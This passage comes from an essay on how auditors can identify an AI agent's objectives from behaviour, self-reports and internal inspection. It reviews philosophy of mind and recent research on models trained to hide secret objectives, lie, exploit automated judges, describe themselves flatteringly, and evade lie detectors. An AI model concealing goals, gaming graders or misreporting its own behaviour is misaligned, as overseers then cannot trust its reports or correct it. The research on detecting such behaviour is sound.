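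The receiver also needs to know how to apply the sentence. Dennett points out that a shorthand has to belong to a general system. One picture of 900 dots can be called "F", but a system that names every possible picture of that size needs names as long as the pictures. In a reproduction test, the executor is part of that system. If the sender and the receiver already share a language model, the text should be credited only with what it saves beyond the model's own guesses. GPT-4o, for example, reproduced the AlpacaEval choices slightly better without the extracted principles than with them. Sending the principles would therefore lengthen the message, because it would have to include the principles themselves and list more exceptions. By Dennett's standard, the principles added nothing to what the executor had already captured.

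All three descriptions of the booking agent compress its original log, so all three pick out real patterns in it. But Dennett asks for reliable prediction across a great variety of situations, and the three don't do equally well by that standard. An objective then differs from a predictive surrogate only in degree. The chain description is a poorer description with a narrower range, and there is no point at which a description stops merely predicting behavior and starts to state what the agent wants. Arghal and colleagues cite a formal measure built on this idea, which scores a system's goal-directedness by how well a supposed utility function predicts its behavior.

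### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

Donald Davidson asked how someone could interpret a speaker of an unknown language, knowing at first only which sentences the speaker holds true. In *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas describe a circle: the interpreter needs the speaker's beliefs to work out the meanings, and the meanings to work out the beliefs. Suppose a stranger says "ploo" whenever it rains. The word may mean "it is raining", or it may mean "it is dry" and the stranger is always wrong about the weather. Davidson breaks the circle with a *principle of charity*, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right, and works out the meanings from there. He considers this assumption part of what interpretation is, so an interpreter can't do without it.

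Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives the interpreter far more to work with. His stranger, Karl, comes with every physical fact about him, including what causes what inside him. Lewis isn't asking how anyone would find out what Karl wants. He is asking how the physical facts make it true that Karl wants it. An interpretation of Karl has to satisfy six constraints as well as it can:

- *Charity*: Karl believes and wants what he ought to, allowing for his evidence and upbringing.
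- *Rationalization*: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- *Truthfulness*: he tries to say things only when they are true, and expects the same of others.
- *Generativity*: a finite and reasonably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
- *Manifestation*: what he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes.
- *Triangle*: his beliefs and desires are the same whether he expresses them in his language or we express them in ours.

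Lewis thinks Davidson's method relies too much on speech. He would first work out Karl's beliefs and desires from everything Karl does, and only then ask what Karl's words mean.

Charity and Rationalization resemble the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said an observer must add to behavior. But Armstrong and Mindermann use the assumptions to guess at something the behavior leaves open, while Lewis treats his principles as part of what "belief" and "desire" mean. On Lewis's view, the meaning of "desire" is therefore enough, without further evidence, to rule out the account on which the booking agent wants high prices but takes what it wants least. Those wants would give the agent no reason to book as it does, so they don't qualify as its wants. This seems to me to match how people use the word "want", and it removes the earlier ambiguity that was hardest to resolve.

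We can't rule out that the agent wants nothing and follows a fixed rule, because Karl might turn out to have no desires at all. For an agent that only picks from a list, "follows the rule of booking the cheapest room" is as short a description as "wants the cheapest room". Talk of wanting becomes useful when the agent finds low prices in many ways, such as comparing sites, waiting for a sale or phoning the hotel, because a single want then describes what would otherwise take many rules.

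*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* raises the worry that Charity and Rationalization might be empty, because on one way of applying them, anything Karl did would trivially confirm both. An interpreter can rescue almost any claim by inventing beliefs. In Dennett's example, someone insists that a woman didn't think a gun was loaded because she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates. Charity counts against such a story unless something in her history would have led her to believe it. Charity offers less protection with AI systems, because Lewis's version assumes that Karl and his interpreters share some basic values, and a system trained on grades may not share them.

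### A machine that looks everything up

Realists about goals think that a want has to be something inside the agent that helps cause its behavior. For the philosopher Jerry Fodor, as Dennett describes him, beliefs are real only if the pattern that observers dimly see in behavior also exists, more clearly, as structures in the brain. If an objective is a state that causes and organizes choices, it has to exist inside the agent, but it doesn't have to resemble a sentence, as beliefs do in Fodor's view.

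Block supports the realists by describing an imaginary machine. Its programmers store every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are sensible. When a person types an opening line, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It searches again after each message. The machine converses as sensibly as a person, but Block thinks that it has the intelligence of a toaster and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

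A booking agent could work this way too. Suppose it always chooses among three rooms, each at one of 200 possible prices. It could look up its choice in a table of 8 million entries, one for each combination of prices. A second agent compares the prices instead. Both book the cheapest room every time, but nothing in the table functions as a want.

Dennett could answer that such tables can't be scaled up. He notes that a small increase in what a system must handle tends to multiply its internal complexity, and that brains must have some compact way of coping. A table with an entry for every 20-word message from a vocabulary of 1,000 words would need 10⁶⁰ entries, and the Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Anything of ordinary size that converses like a person therefore isn't a table, which makes its behavior good evidence about what is inside. But this argument doesn't rule out small tables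 like the booking table, which would fit on a phone. And Block needs a conversational table only to be possible, because his claim is about what intelligence is.

He might also say that the table barely wants anything. He observes that a thermostat's states are hardly about heat, since the same device could control the water level in a tank. Similarly, the booking table could be used to pick the lightest of three parcels. But the program that compares three numbers could be used that way too, so this doesn't distinguish the two agents.

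*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the linguistic behavior of Block's machine, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. Even if this argument works for conversation, we can't use it to tell the two booking agents apart, because they behave the same way.

The remaining option is to accept that the table wants low prices as much as the comparing program does, as Dennett's theory implies. This view runs into difficulty when someone alters the agents. Making the comparing program pick the largest number instead of the smallest changes every booking with unequal prices, while changing one entry in the table changes only one booking. Dennett can reply that predicting the effects of such changes requires knowing the agent's design. That is a fair answer, but it means that a developer who wants to correct an agent needs to know more than what it wants in Dennett's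 sense.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, takes a position between the two. He ties attitudes to inner states, but holds that which attitude a state is depends on the role it usually plays in things of the same kind. In one model of calculator, a certain hardware state means that a particular number is in register 17. A defective calculator in that state still has the number in the register, even if the state no longer does its usual job. Similarly, a damaged copy of the booking agent might still want low prices while booking expensive rooms.

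### When two descriptions do equally well

Suppose the price and score descriptions each correctly predict 970 of 1,000 varied bookings. They miss different ones, and neither set of misses has a pattern that could be used to improve either description. Dennett describes a similar case in which Brown and Jones interpret a woman named Ella. Their accounts are about equally good overall, but Brown's predicts that she will kill herself and Jones's doesn't. Even if she does, Dennett says, Jones can count this as one of the errors he had allowed for, just as Brown does when he wrongly predicts whether she will order steak or lobster. If neither account does better in the long run, no deeper fact determines what Ella believed and wanted.

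Philosophers call this *indeterminacy*, meaning that there is no fact about which attitude the agent has. When evidence merely underdetermines a theory, there may still be a fact that the evidence doesn't settle. Dennett concedes that details from Ella's last moments, and perhaps earlier ones, would have favored Brown, but says that they are visible only to someone who leaves the intentional stance and looks at her internal workings. A realist would reply that those workings are the best evidence of what she intended, and in a case this serious the reply is hard to reject.

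Davidson compares rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers. The comparison fits Zynda's 1-to-10 scale for beliefs, but not the price and score descriptions, which predict different bookings. Dennett also objects to the comparison because rival interpretations can make different predictions.

Lewis is less willing to accept ties. If someone proved that two conflicting interpretations fitted all his constraints perfectly, he would conclude that a constraint was missing. He does allow indeterminacy where no interpretation fits perfectly, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. He later suggests, as one option, keeping only what the best interpretations agree on. The best interpretations of the booking agent might agree that it avoids rooms that are both expensive and likely to score badly.

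### Beliefs that change with the prompt

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) apply Dennett's approach to language models and find that it settles much less than it does for people. They want to test methods for detecting deception by a model, which requires examples that are definitely deceptive or honest. Deception means trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, so every label depends on what the model believes and wants.

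We can usually assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, so its actions reveal something about its beliefs. Smith and colleagues point out that a language model's desires are uncertain as well as its beliefs.

The beliefs also seem to change with the prompt. When the team told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise, though telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret agent who assures the president that some documents are secure, although its instructions described a security incident. It added stage directions about its posture and steady voice. After role-play prompts like these, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. A benchmark would count the secret agent's answer as dishonest,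 but an author who writes a lying character isn't lying. If telling Gemini it was Qwen changed what it believed about itself, its false answers were sincere.

There is little in a conversation to check these readings against. When a person's actions contradict their words, the actions usually reveal more, but when a chatbot contradicts itself, we have only its words to compare. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act. If a booking agent promises low prices and then knowingly books K at a higher price, that is stronger evidence than any chatbot could give.

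Both sides can accept that these difficulties show current attributions are poorly constrained. Dennett would say that there may be no fact about exactly what the model believes when the intentional stance doesn't yield a stable interpretation. A realist would say that nobody has yet found the states that would settle what the model believes.

### The network and the character

Even if a chatbot's goal is stable, it may belong to either the network or the character the network writes. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how a network first learns to predict text, which requires it to model the people and fictional characters who appear there. Further training then refines one character, the Assistant, whose side of the conversation the network writes. According to the persona selection model, the Assistant's traits largely explain the behavior users see.

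This explains some surprising results. Training a network to insert security flaws into code can lead it to express a wish to harm people, presumably because someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. This wider change doesn't appear when the users in the training data ask for insecure code, since writing it is then merely helpful.

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant is the only source of goals. They describe several possibilities:

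| View | What has goals | Is understanding the Assistant enough to predict the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters, which the network simulates | Yes |
| Router | The characters, and perhaps a simple mechanism that chooses among them | No |
| Actor | Another humanlike character, who plays the Assistant | Only if the portrayal is faithful |
| Author | The implied author of a story in which the Assistant appears | No |
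| Shoggoth, named after a fictional monster | The network itself, which plays the Assistant for its own ends | No |

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. Heads meant the model would get a dice problem, which it likes, and tails meant it would help poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions of the message, the network before further training usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. The trained model's preference therefore affected text that wasn't the Assistant's. The network itself may have acquired the preference, the Assistant's traits may have leaked into other characters, or the network may have learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations show which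 of the views is right.

A router, which switches between characters, is the most awkward case for anyone trying to assign an objective to a single owner. Suppose developers train a network to be knowledgeable but deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a character who knows the results and lies. Or it could usually play Alice, who has knowledge up to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever someone mentions those Olympics. Marks and colleagues point out that in the second case the system misleads people even though neither character lies.

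A booking agent could pursue grades in the same way, by playing a thrifty character when evaluators reward low prices and a comfort-loving one when they reward comfort. Neither character cares about grades, but describing the whole system as seeking high grades predicts its behavior best. Dennett can accept all of these patterns as real and see no further question about who has the goal. A realist would ask what mechanism switches between the characters. If it is a crude response to certain words in the grading rules, it may fail when the wording changes, and the grade-seeking description will then stop predicting what the agent does.

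### What the dispute changes in practice

Much of an auditor's work doesn't depend on which side is right. Both sides can use the price description to forecast ordinary bookings, and both have reason to test it with hidden fees and new grading rules, because neither thinks matching a log is enough. Whether one correction will change many bookings or only one depends on how the agent works, and Dennett doesn't deny that there are facts about that. Both sides also face the question of what the agent would do if it had the authority to sign contracts.

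The dispute does affect when to stop investigating. If two descriptions fit an agent's behavior equally well in every test, a realist has a reason to study the agent's internal workings to find out which is true. Dennett would study those workings only to improve the predictions or to prepare for a repair.

The disagreement between realists and Dennett also affects what researchers should conclude when they search for an objective inside an agent and don't find one. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. No part of the program need represent that tactic, since each discovered attack may emerge from a separate search for good moves. If researchers looked inside the booking agent and found no common cause behind its cheap bookings, a realist would conclude that "wants low prices" was only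 a surrogate. For Dennett, the description would still be true as long as it kept predicting well.

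## Does the agent's own account of its goals add evidence?

An auditor who can't tell from the bookings what the booking agent wants might ask it. Suppose it answers, "I look for the lowest suitable price." An agent that wants low prices could say this because it is true. An agent that wants to favor chain K could say it because people usually describe booking software that way and it learned from their descriptions. An agent that wants high grades could say it because evaluators like to hear it.

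An agent's answer is an *accurate self-report* if it matches the agent's behavior, and all three answers do as long as K stays cheapest. It is a *grounded self-report* if the internal state that produces the bookings also causes the answer. The chain agent's answer is accurate but not grounded, because its attachment to K causes its bookings but not its answer. The grade-seeking agent's wish for high grades causes both, so its answer meets the shared-cause condition even though it misstates the objective. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) therefore also requires a grounded report to name the true cause, and reserves the word "introspection" for reports that are both accurate and grounded.

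Grounding matters most when the agent's preferences change. If the developers retrain the agent to prefer comfort, a grounded report should change too, while a report copied from descriptions of booking software will still give "lowest price" as the goal. Grounding also matters when nobody can compare the report with behavior, as with the ten-year contract that the agent has never had the authority to sign.

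An agent's report of its goals is one of its outputs, so asking for one doesn't remove the hardest ambiguity in behavior. An agent that wants high prices but always chooses what it wants least might also give the answer it least wants to give. A self-report counts for more than another observed choice only if there is evidence about what causes it, or evidence of *privileged access*, meaning that the system has information about itself that an outsider with the same behavioral record lacks.

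### What people say about their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe why they chose something, so they give a plausible reason instead. In one experiment, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when the experimenters asked about it.

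In the same year, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows compared self-reports with outsiders' guesses. Participants read a file about a job applicant and rated her. The experimenters varied the file, for example by adding that she had spilled coffee during an interview. Participants then said how much each fact had influenced their ratings, while people who had not read the file guessed how much such facts would influence someone. The two sets of answers were nearly the same. Except for ratings of the applicant's intelligence, neither set matched the effects the experimenters measured. The participants seem to have relied on the same common beliefs about judgment as the outsiders.

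In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants two photographs and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain the choice, but sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other one. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by citing a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. In later work, they found that people who had accepted a swapped face became more likely to pick it in another round. A report can therefore match later choices because it changed them, which is a good reason to collect an AI system's reports and choices in separate conversations.

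Several psychologists replied that these results support a narrower conclusion. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that in many of the experiments each participant saw only one version of the materials, so they could not know how they would have reacted to another. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report fairly well on what they are attending to while they solve a problem, and much worse on why they did something when asked afterwards. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment but had a trained interviewer help some participants recall how they had chosen. Those participants noticed 80 percent of the swaps.

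Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned the stockings result in 2014. Shoppers may have looked from left to right and kept the latest pair whenever it was no worse than the one before. Position would then affect the choice only by setting the order in which they compared the pairs, and a shopper who denied that it mattered would be less wrong than it appears. That shopper may also be right that the goal was to find the best pair. The experiments mostly show that people misjudge what led them to a particular choice. They provide much less evidence about whether people know what they were trying to achieve, which matters more to an auditor.

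### Preferences that nobody described

Researchers can train chosen preferences into a language model, whereas they can't know a human subject's preferences exactly. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose on behalf of fictional characters with randomly generated tastes, then asked the models how heavily they had weighed each attribute.

In their version of the experiment, Atkinson and colleagues train a model on choices between options such as hotels. Each hotel has five attributes, such as noise and guest rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1. If a character's weights are −100 for noise, 50 for rating and 0 for the rest, a hotel with noise of 0.3 and a rating of 0.4 scores −30 + 20 = −10. A second hotel with noise of 0.5 and a rating of 1 scores −50 + 50 = 0, so the character prefers it. The training data contains pairs of hotels and the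 correct choice, but not the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers ask the model to rate each attribute's importance from −100 to 100.

Because the weights are random, a model can't get them right by guessing what travelers usually like. Plunkett and colleagues found correlations near 0.5 between the weights the models reported and those that guided their choices, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Training the models to report more accurately raised the correlation, including for decisions that the researchers hadn't trained them to make.

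In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) write that this experiment has strong controls against the model guessing from the input, but that the model may be reporting stored knowledge instead of monitoring its decision as it happens. Stored knowledge would be enough to identify an objective, provided that the model's choices draw on the same knowledge.

Atkinson and colleagues tested whether a model's reports of its preferences match the preferences inferred from its choices. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on the choices of 100 characters but never trained it to report preferences. At an early snapshot, the inferred preferences already correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but the model's reports correlated at only 0.25 with the inferred preferences. At a later snapshot, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. A reproduction test on the choices would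 barely have distinguished the two snapshots, even though they differed greatly in how well the reports matched the inferred preferences.

Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about as well, but their reports didn't recover in this way. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters even ended up giving reports somewhat opposite to their choices, and the researchers can't explain why.

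The improvement in reporting seems to depend on where the network stores the preferences. A network processes its input in a series of layers, and training had changed only a small set of weights added to each layer. When the researchers removed these added weights layer by layer, the later snapshot lost its preferences five or six layers earlier than the first one did. They then tried to produce the improvement deliberately by training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report accurately, and its reports became markedly more accurate. They hypothesize that a model can put a preference into words only if it stores the preference early enough for its existing language machinery to use.

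The researchers looked for a shared cause by training 32 pairs of models on new characters. Both models in each pair chose well, but the one that started from the early snapshot reported poorly and the one that started from the later snapshot reported well. For each model, the researchers estimated how much every added component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 for the models that reported well and 0.08 for those that reported poorly. The researchers also kept only the components that mattered most for one task and ran the other task with them. The models that reported well needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the training's effect.

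This is the best evidence so far that an accurate report can share a cause with the behavior it describes, but it can't show that any individual report does. Scores varied so much among the accurate reporters that some looked like the inaccurate ones. Such a model may be a "correct confabulator", whose report is accurate but has a different cause from its behavior. Every accurate reporter came from the later snapshot, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much of the gap is due to accurate reporting and how much to longer training.

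The experiment also avoids the difficulty with the grade-seeking agent, because the researchers chose the weights and could check the reports against them. In an agent whose objective is unknown, the components shared between its bookings and its answers might encode a wish for grades. The models were also reporting the tastes of a character they had learned to represent, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can report an objective of its own in the same way.

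### A general theory of AI assistants

The results look much worse when researchers ask models about tendencies that nobody installed. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used nine existing behavioral tests, including ones for lying under pressure, reward hacking and breaking company policy. In one, a model answers questions in many school and professional subjects, and the experimenter pushes back on its correct answers. The researchers measured how often the model gave in on each subject and asked it to predict those rates. They did this for 12 models from six companies, counting some twice because they ran them both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

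The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked the same about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown its own past results | 0.19 |
| Another model, shown the same past results | 0.28 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
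| The model, asked about AI agents in general and shown the exact items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged, with the exact items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was almost useless without the test items. Including the items helped, but asking about AI agents in general worked about as well, with the two scores (0.24 and 0.28) within the margin of error. Each model's answers matched its own behavior only slightly better than other models' behavior (0.27 versus 0.25). This closely resembles what Nisbett and Bellows found in people, with a general theory of AI assistants in place of common beliefs about how people judge. The most advanced models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

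These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because a model would then have nothing distinctive to know about itself. Models do behave nearly alike on questions of ability, where Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 percent of the measurable variation was specific to a model. On tests of how agents follow policies, the estimate reached about 97 percent. When a model was given the exact items, its answers added a little to what other models' behavior predicted. This isn't clear evidence of self-knowledge, because the model could have just read the items well in a way the other models didn't.

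Asking about "you" did consistently make the answers more flattering. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. On tests of ability, they gave themselves higher scores. An auditor who wants to know how often the booking agent would hide a fee from a traveler might therefore do better to ask how often booking agents in general would do so.

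Models can report Prometheus's taste in hotels but not how often they themselves give in to pushback. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a property of a single response exists in the network while it produces that response, whereas a rate across many situations is never represented at any one time and only follows from how the network responds to each case. On this view, if the booking agent has a stored preference for low prices that enters every decision, it might draw on that preference to report its goal. If "wants low prices" only summarizes many separate habits, there may be no such state to draw on, and the agent would have to work out its goal from its record, as an outsider does. The study's finding about rates also may not extend to goals, because a person can know what they want without knowing how often they will act on it.

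Training a model on a record of its own behavior can also make its self-descriptions out of date. When Blandfort and Pawar tried this, the models improved at the predictions they had practiced, but the training changed their behavior, so they were partly describing how they had behaved before training.

### Does a model know more than an outsider?

A test for privileged access has to rule out any way of finding the answer that an outsider could also use. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which researchers sort sentences into two groups by a model's internal activity and ask the model to predict the group for new sentences. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so success didn't require access to that activity. When Singh and colleagues replaced one set of groups with arbitrary ones unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell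 nearly to that of always guessing the more common group.

The usual test for privileged access is to train two models on the same data about one of them. If the model learning about itself does better than the other, it has presumably used information that wasn't in the data. Two studies from 2026 applied this test and got opposite results.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked models whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behavior. In one example, Google's Gemma model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the code's "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. A model that understood why it had gone wrong should be able to predict the effect of this edit. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 24,000 such questions about themselves, and trained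 separate copies on the same number of questions about the other model. Each model's behavior was predicted as well by the other model as by the model itself.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite for Qwen3.6-27B. The model was given an "observer" role, alongside the user and assistant roles, and trained in that role to answer questions about what the assistant would do or had done. The tests covered five kinds of misbehavior, such as cheating on coding tasks or changing a moral judgment to please the user. The score is the probability that a monitor gives a higher suspicion rating to a randomly chosen case of misbehavior than to a randomly chosen innocent case, so guessing scores 0.5. The observer averaged 0.907, while two larger outside models trained on the same data averaged 0.684 and 0.647.

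| | Karvonen and colleagues | *Introspective Oversight* |
|---|---|---|
| Question at test time | Would this edit change the behavior? | Did the assistant misbehave here? |
| Model studied | Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.6-27B |
| Outsider | The other model, of similar size | Two larger models |
| Roles reversed | Yes | No |
| Relation of test to training | New cases of the same kind | Different tasks |
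| Result | No advantage | Large advantage |

Reversing the roles guards against mistaking general predictive skill for self-knowledge. If Qwen were simply better than Llama at this sort of prediction, it would beat Llama at predicting Qwen, but it would also beat Llama at predicting Llama. Without the reversed comparison, the oversight result could partly reflect a difference in how well the models suit the task.

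The study's results suggest that the trained outside monitors were either weak to begin with or poorly served by their training. They scored far lower than a more capable outside model that only read the transcripts, with no training on the assistant, which scored 0.828. The observer's lead over this best outside monitor is 0.079, about a third of its lead over the better of the two trained ones. When the monitors reasoned before answering, the observer's lead over an outside monitor disappeared (0.823 to 0.822).

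Some of the disagreement may be genuine. Atkinson and colleagues found that a model with 32 billion parameters accurately reported new preferences but smaller ones did not, so 8-billion-parameter models may be too small to show an advantage. The form of the test could also matter. An outsider with thousands of examples of the same kind can learn the pattern from the data, so a model's access to itself might help mainly when the test differs from the training. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that it may take more data to appear when the questions are varied. An earlier study by Belinda Li and colleagues found an advantage with the same pair of models on a narrower task, predicting whether removing a planted hint would change an answer.

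Even if the observer's advantage is real, it might not come from observing an objective. The observer's largest gains were on tests where the assistant's answer shifted with the user's opinion or with its own values. Knowing what the assistant would have said otherwise helps to detect such a shift, and a model with the same weights can estimate this by considering the question afresh. That counts as privileged access, because an outsider can't do it as well. But an auditor with a copy of the agent can get the same information by running the copy on the altered prompt. The paper also asks whether the observer introspects or only models the assistant's behavior.

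Singh and colleagues think that introspection in a strong sense requires a model to represent its state as its own, not just have access to it. A reliable report doesn't prove that the model does this. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain internal number gets too high could be right every time without representing anything about itself. They also tested a related claim, that models can notice when researchers tamper with their internal activity. Four open models often gave the same answer when only the prompt was unusual as when their activity had been altered, which suggests that they detected something odd rather than the tampering specifically. A report that reliably tracks the booking agent's preference for K would still be useful to an auditor who knew what triggered it, even if it worked like that simple rule.

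### Teaching models to admit a goal

An agent may know its goal and deny it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to make OpenAI's GPT-4.1 more likely to admit such a goal. They trained it on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer was correct. None of the exchanges involved a hidden goal.

They then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors using only American Airlines, even at a far higher cost. This resembles our booking agent that favors chain K, except that the model's instructions included the preference and a requirement to keep it confidential. When the researchers later asked the original GPT-4.1 whether it had a hidden objective, it always denied it. The trained version nearly always reported the objective, and almost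 never reported one when it had none. A score that combines missed cases and false alarms rose from 0 to 0.98. Further questions recovered between 28 and 100 percent of the objective's details, depending on the task.

The training seems to have taught the model to report what it believed. One variant used questions so hard that the model was consistently and confidently wrong. Most of the benefit disappeared when the "honest" confessions were based on the correct answers, but much of it came back when they were based on the model's mistaken beliefs.

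But the model could read its secret objective in its instructions, so the experiment tested whether it would disclose a goal, not whether it could discover one. It confessed to the instructed objective whether or not it had succeeded in carrying it out. In another variant, the original GPT-4.1 carried out the tasks and the trained version answered questions about the transcripts. Detection dropped only slightly. The trained version hadn't made any of the choices, so its confession was accurate without being based on whatever had produced those choices.

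Li and colleagues warn that their results might not carry over to goals that a model acquires in training, which it may pursue without being able to describe them. They also found that when a user contradicted the system instructions, the trained model obeyed those instructions in 61 percent of cases instead of 72, so some of its confessions may reflect weaker obedience to the order to keep quiet.

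Results from June 2026 show that the answers can be unreliable without such training. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions to Llama 3.3 70B, a model that researchers often use for experiments on hidden goals. Its answers to four were false confessions, including one that it had a hidden objective. They put the same questions to a version that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how an automated judge scores answers. This version answered yes when asked if it had a "hidden objective", no for a "secret objective", and yes for a "secret objective to take over the world".

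The second model's answer about a hidden objective was correct, but it isn't evidence of the planted goal, because the ordinary model gave the same answer. A confession is evidence only to the extent that agents with the goal confess more often than agents without it. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the booking agent favors K, and that 60 percent of agents that favor K would admit it. When asked about four particular traits it didn't have, Llama falsely confessed about 20 percent of the time. At that rate, a confession raises the auditor's probability from 10 to 25 percent. Two newer Qwen models falsely confessed at most 2.5 percent of the time, and at a rate of 2.5 percent, a confession raises the probability to 73 percent. A denial lowers it only to about 5 percent in either case, because 40 percent of agents that favor K would also deny it.

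### Can planted goals validate a method for unplanted ones?

To measure how often agents report their goals, researchers have to plant goals, and as with the two cheese models, it is hard to be sure that a planted goal is really there. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something and found little evidence that most of them held the belief they were supposedly concealing. One example is a model trained to treat every user as female and to deny knowing the user's gender. If it has acquired the belief, it should apply it in situations its training didn't cover, for instance by choosing feminine forms when it translates the user's sentence "I went to the bakery" into French. One earlier model of this kind assumed that the user was male 23 percent of the time. Cooney and colleagues trained their own versions, using only examples in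 which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. These versions showed the intended belief in 60 and 78 percent of new cases.

That precaution also biases the test. Researchers can show that a model is lying only if they can detect what it believes, so the test includes only lies that some method can already detect. A judge that read the models' reasoning was 82 percent accurate, with lies and honest answers weighted equally, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning was readable.

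How researchers plant a goal also affects how well it can be detected. Cooney and colleagues tested three other lie detectors, which had typical accuracies between 81 and 85 percent on models prompted to lie, but only 50 to 65 percent on models trained to lie, where guessing would score 50. These results are a reason not to expect the near-perfect detection in *Spilling the Beans*, which used goals written in a prompt, to extend to goals from training.

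A self-report method that works for some trained-in behaviors may fail for others. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested an existing method that trains an add-on across many models with planted behaviors, then attaches it to a new model to make that model describe its own planted behavior. The new model always reported some of the seven hidden behaviors correctly but never did so for others, where over 95 percent of its answers confidently described behaviors it didn't have. An auditor with a new model couldn't tell from a report's confidence whether it was correct.

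Their own method trains a separate add-on for each model and detected all seven behaviors. It could also report broad misbehavior that wasn't obvious from the training data. But it needs the data that taught the behavior. Developers have that data when they are worried about a particular round of training, but an objective that emerged from long and varied training may have no such dataset. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar limit for tools that turn a network's internal activity into text. These tools had helped auditors find planted quirks but didn't help predict the effects of edits on ordinary behavior.

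Tests on planted goals are therefore better for identifying bad methods than for confirming good ones. If a method can't get a model to report a goal that researchers installed deliberately, it is unlikely to do better with one that arose by accident. Success gives some support for using the method on goals that arise in a similar way. That support is stronger if the method also works on goals installed by quite different means, such as examples, invented documents and rewards.

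A self-report can still help without such validation if the auditor can check it. Suppose the booking agent says it takes the first suitable room on the page, the habit that the three original descriptions left out. The answer may be a confabulation, but the auditor now knows to test it by shuffling the listings.

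## Can looking inside the system identify its objective?

Atkinson and colleagues had to examine the network components behind a model's reports and choices to find out whether the two had a shared cause. Researchers can also look inside a system for the objective itself, without asking it anything. The most direct method is to change an internal state and see whether the output changes as predicted, as Geiger and colleagues did with their tiny network.

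### From Texas to California

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to study how the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a direct link between the question and "Austin". The researchers traced which *features* contributed to the answer. A feature is a component of a network's activity that responds to something recognizable. A feature that responded to Texas became active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed it and put a "California" feature in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, there would be no reason to expect replacing the state to produce that answer.

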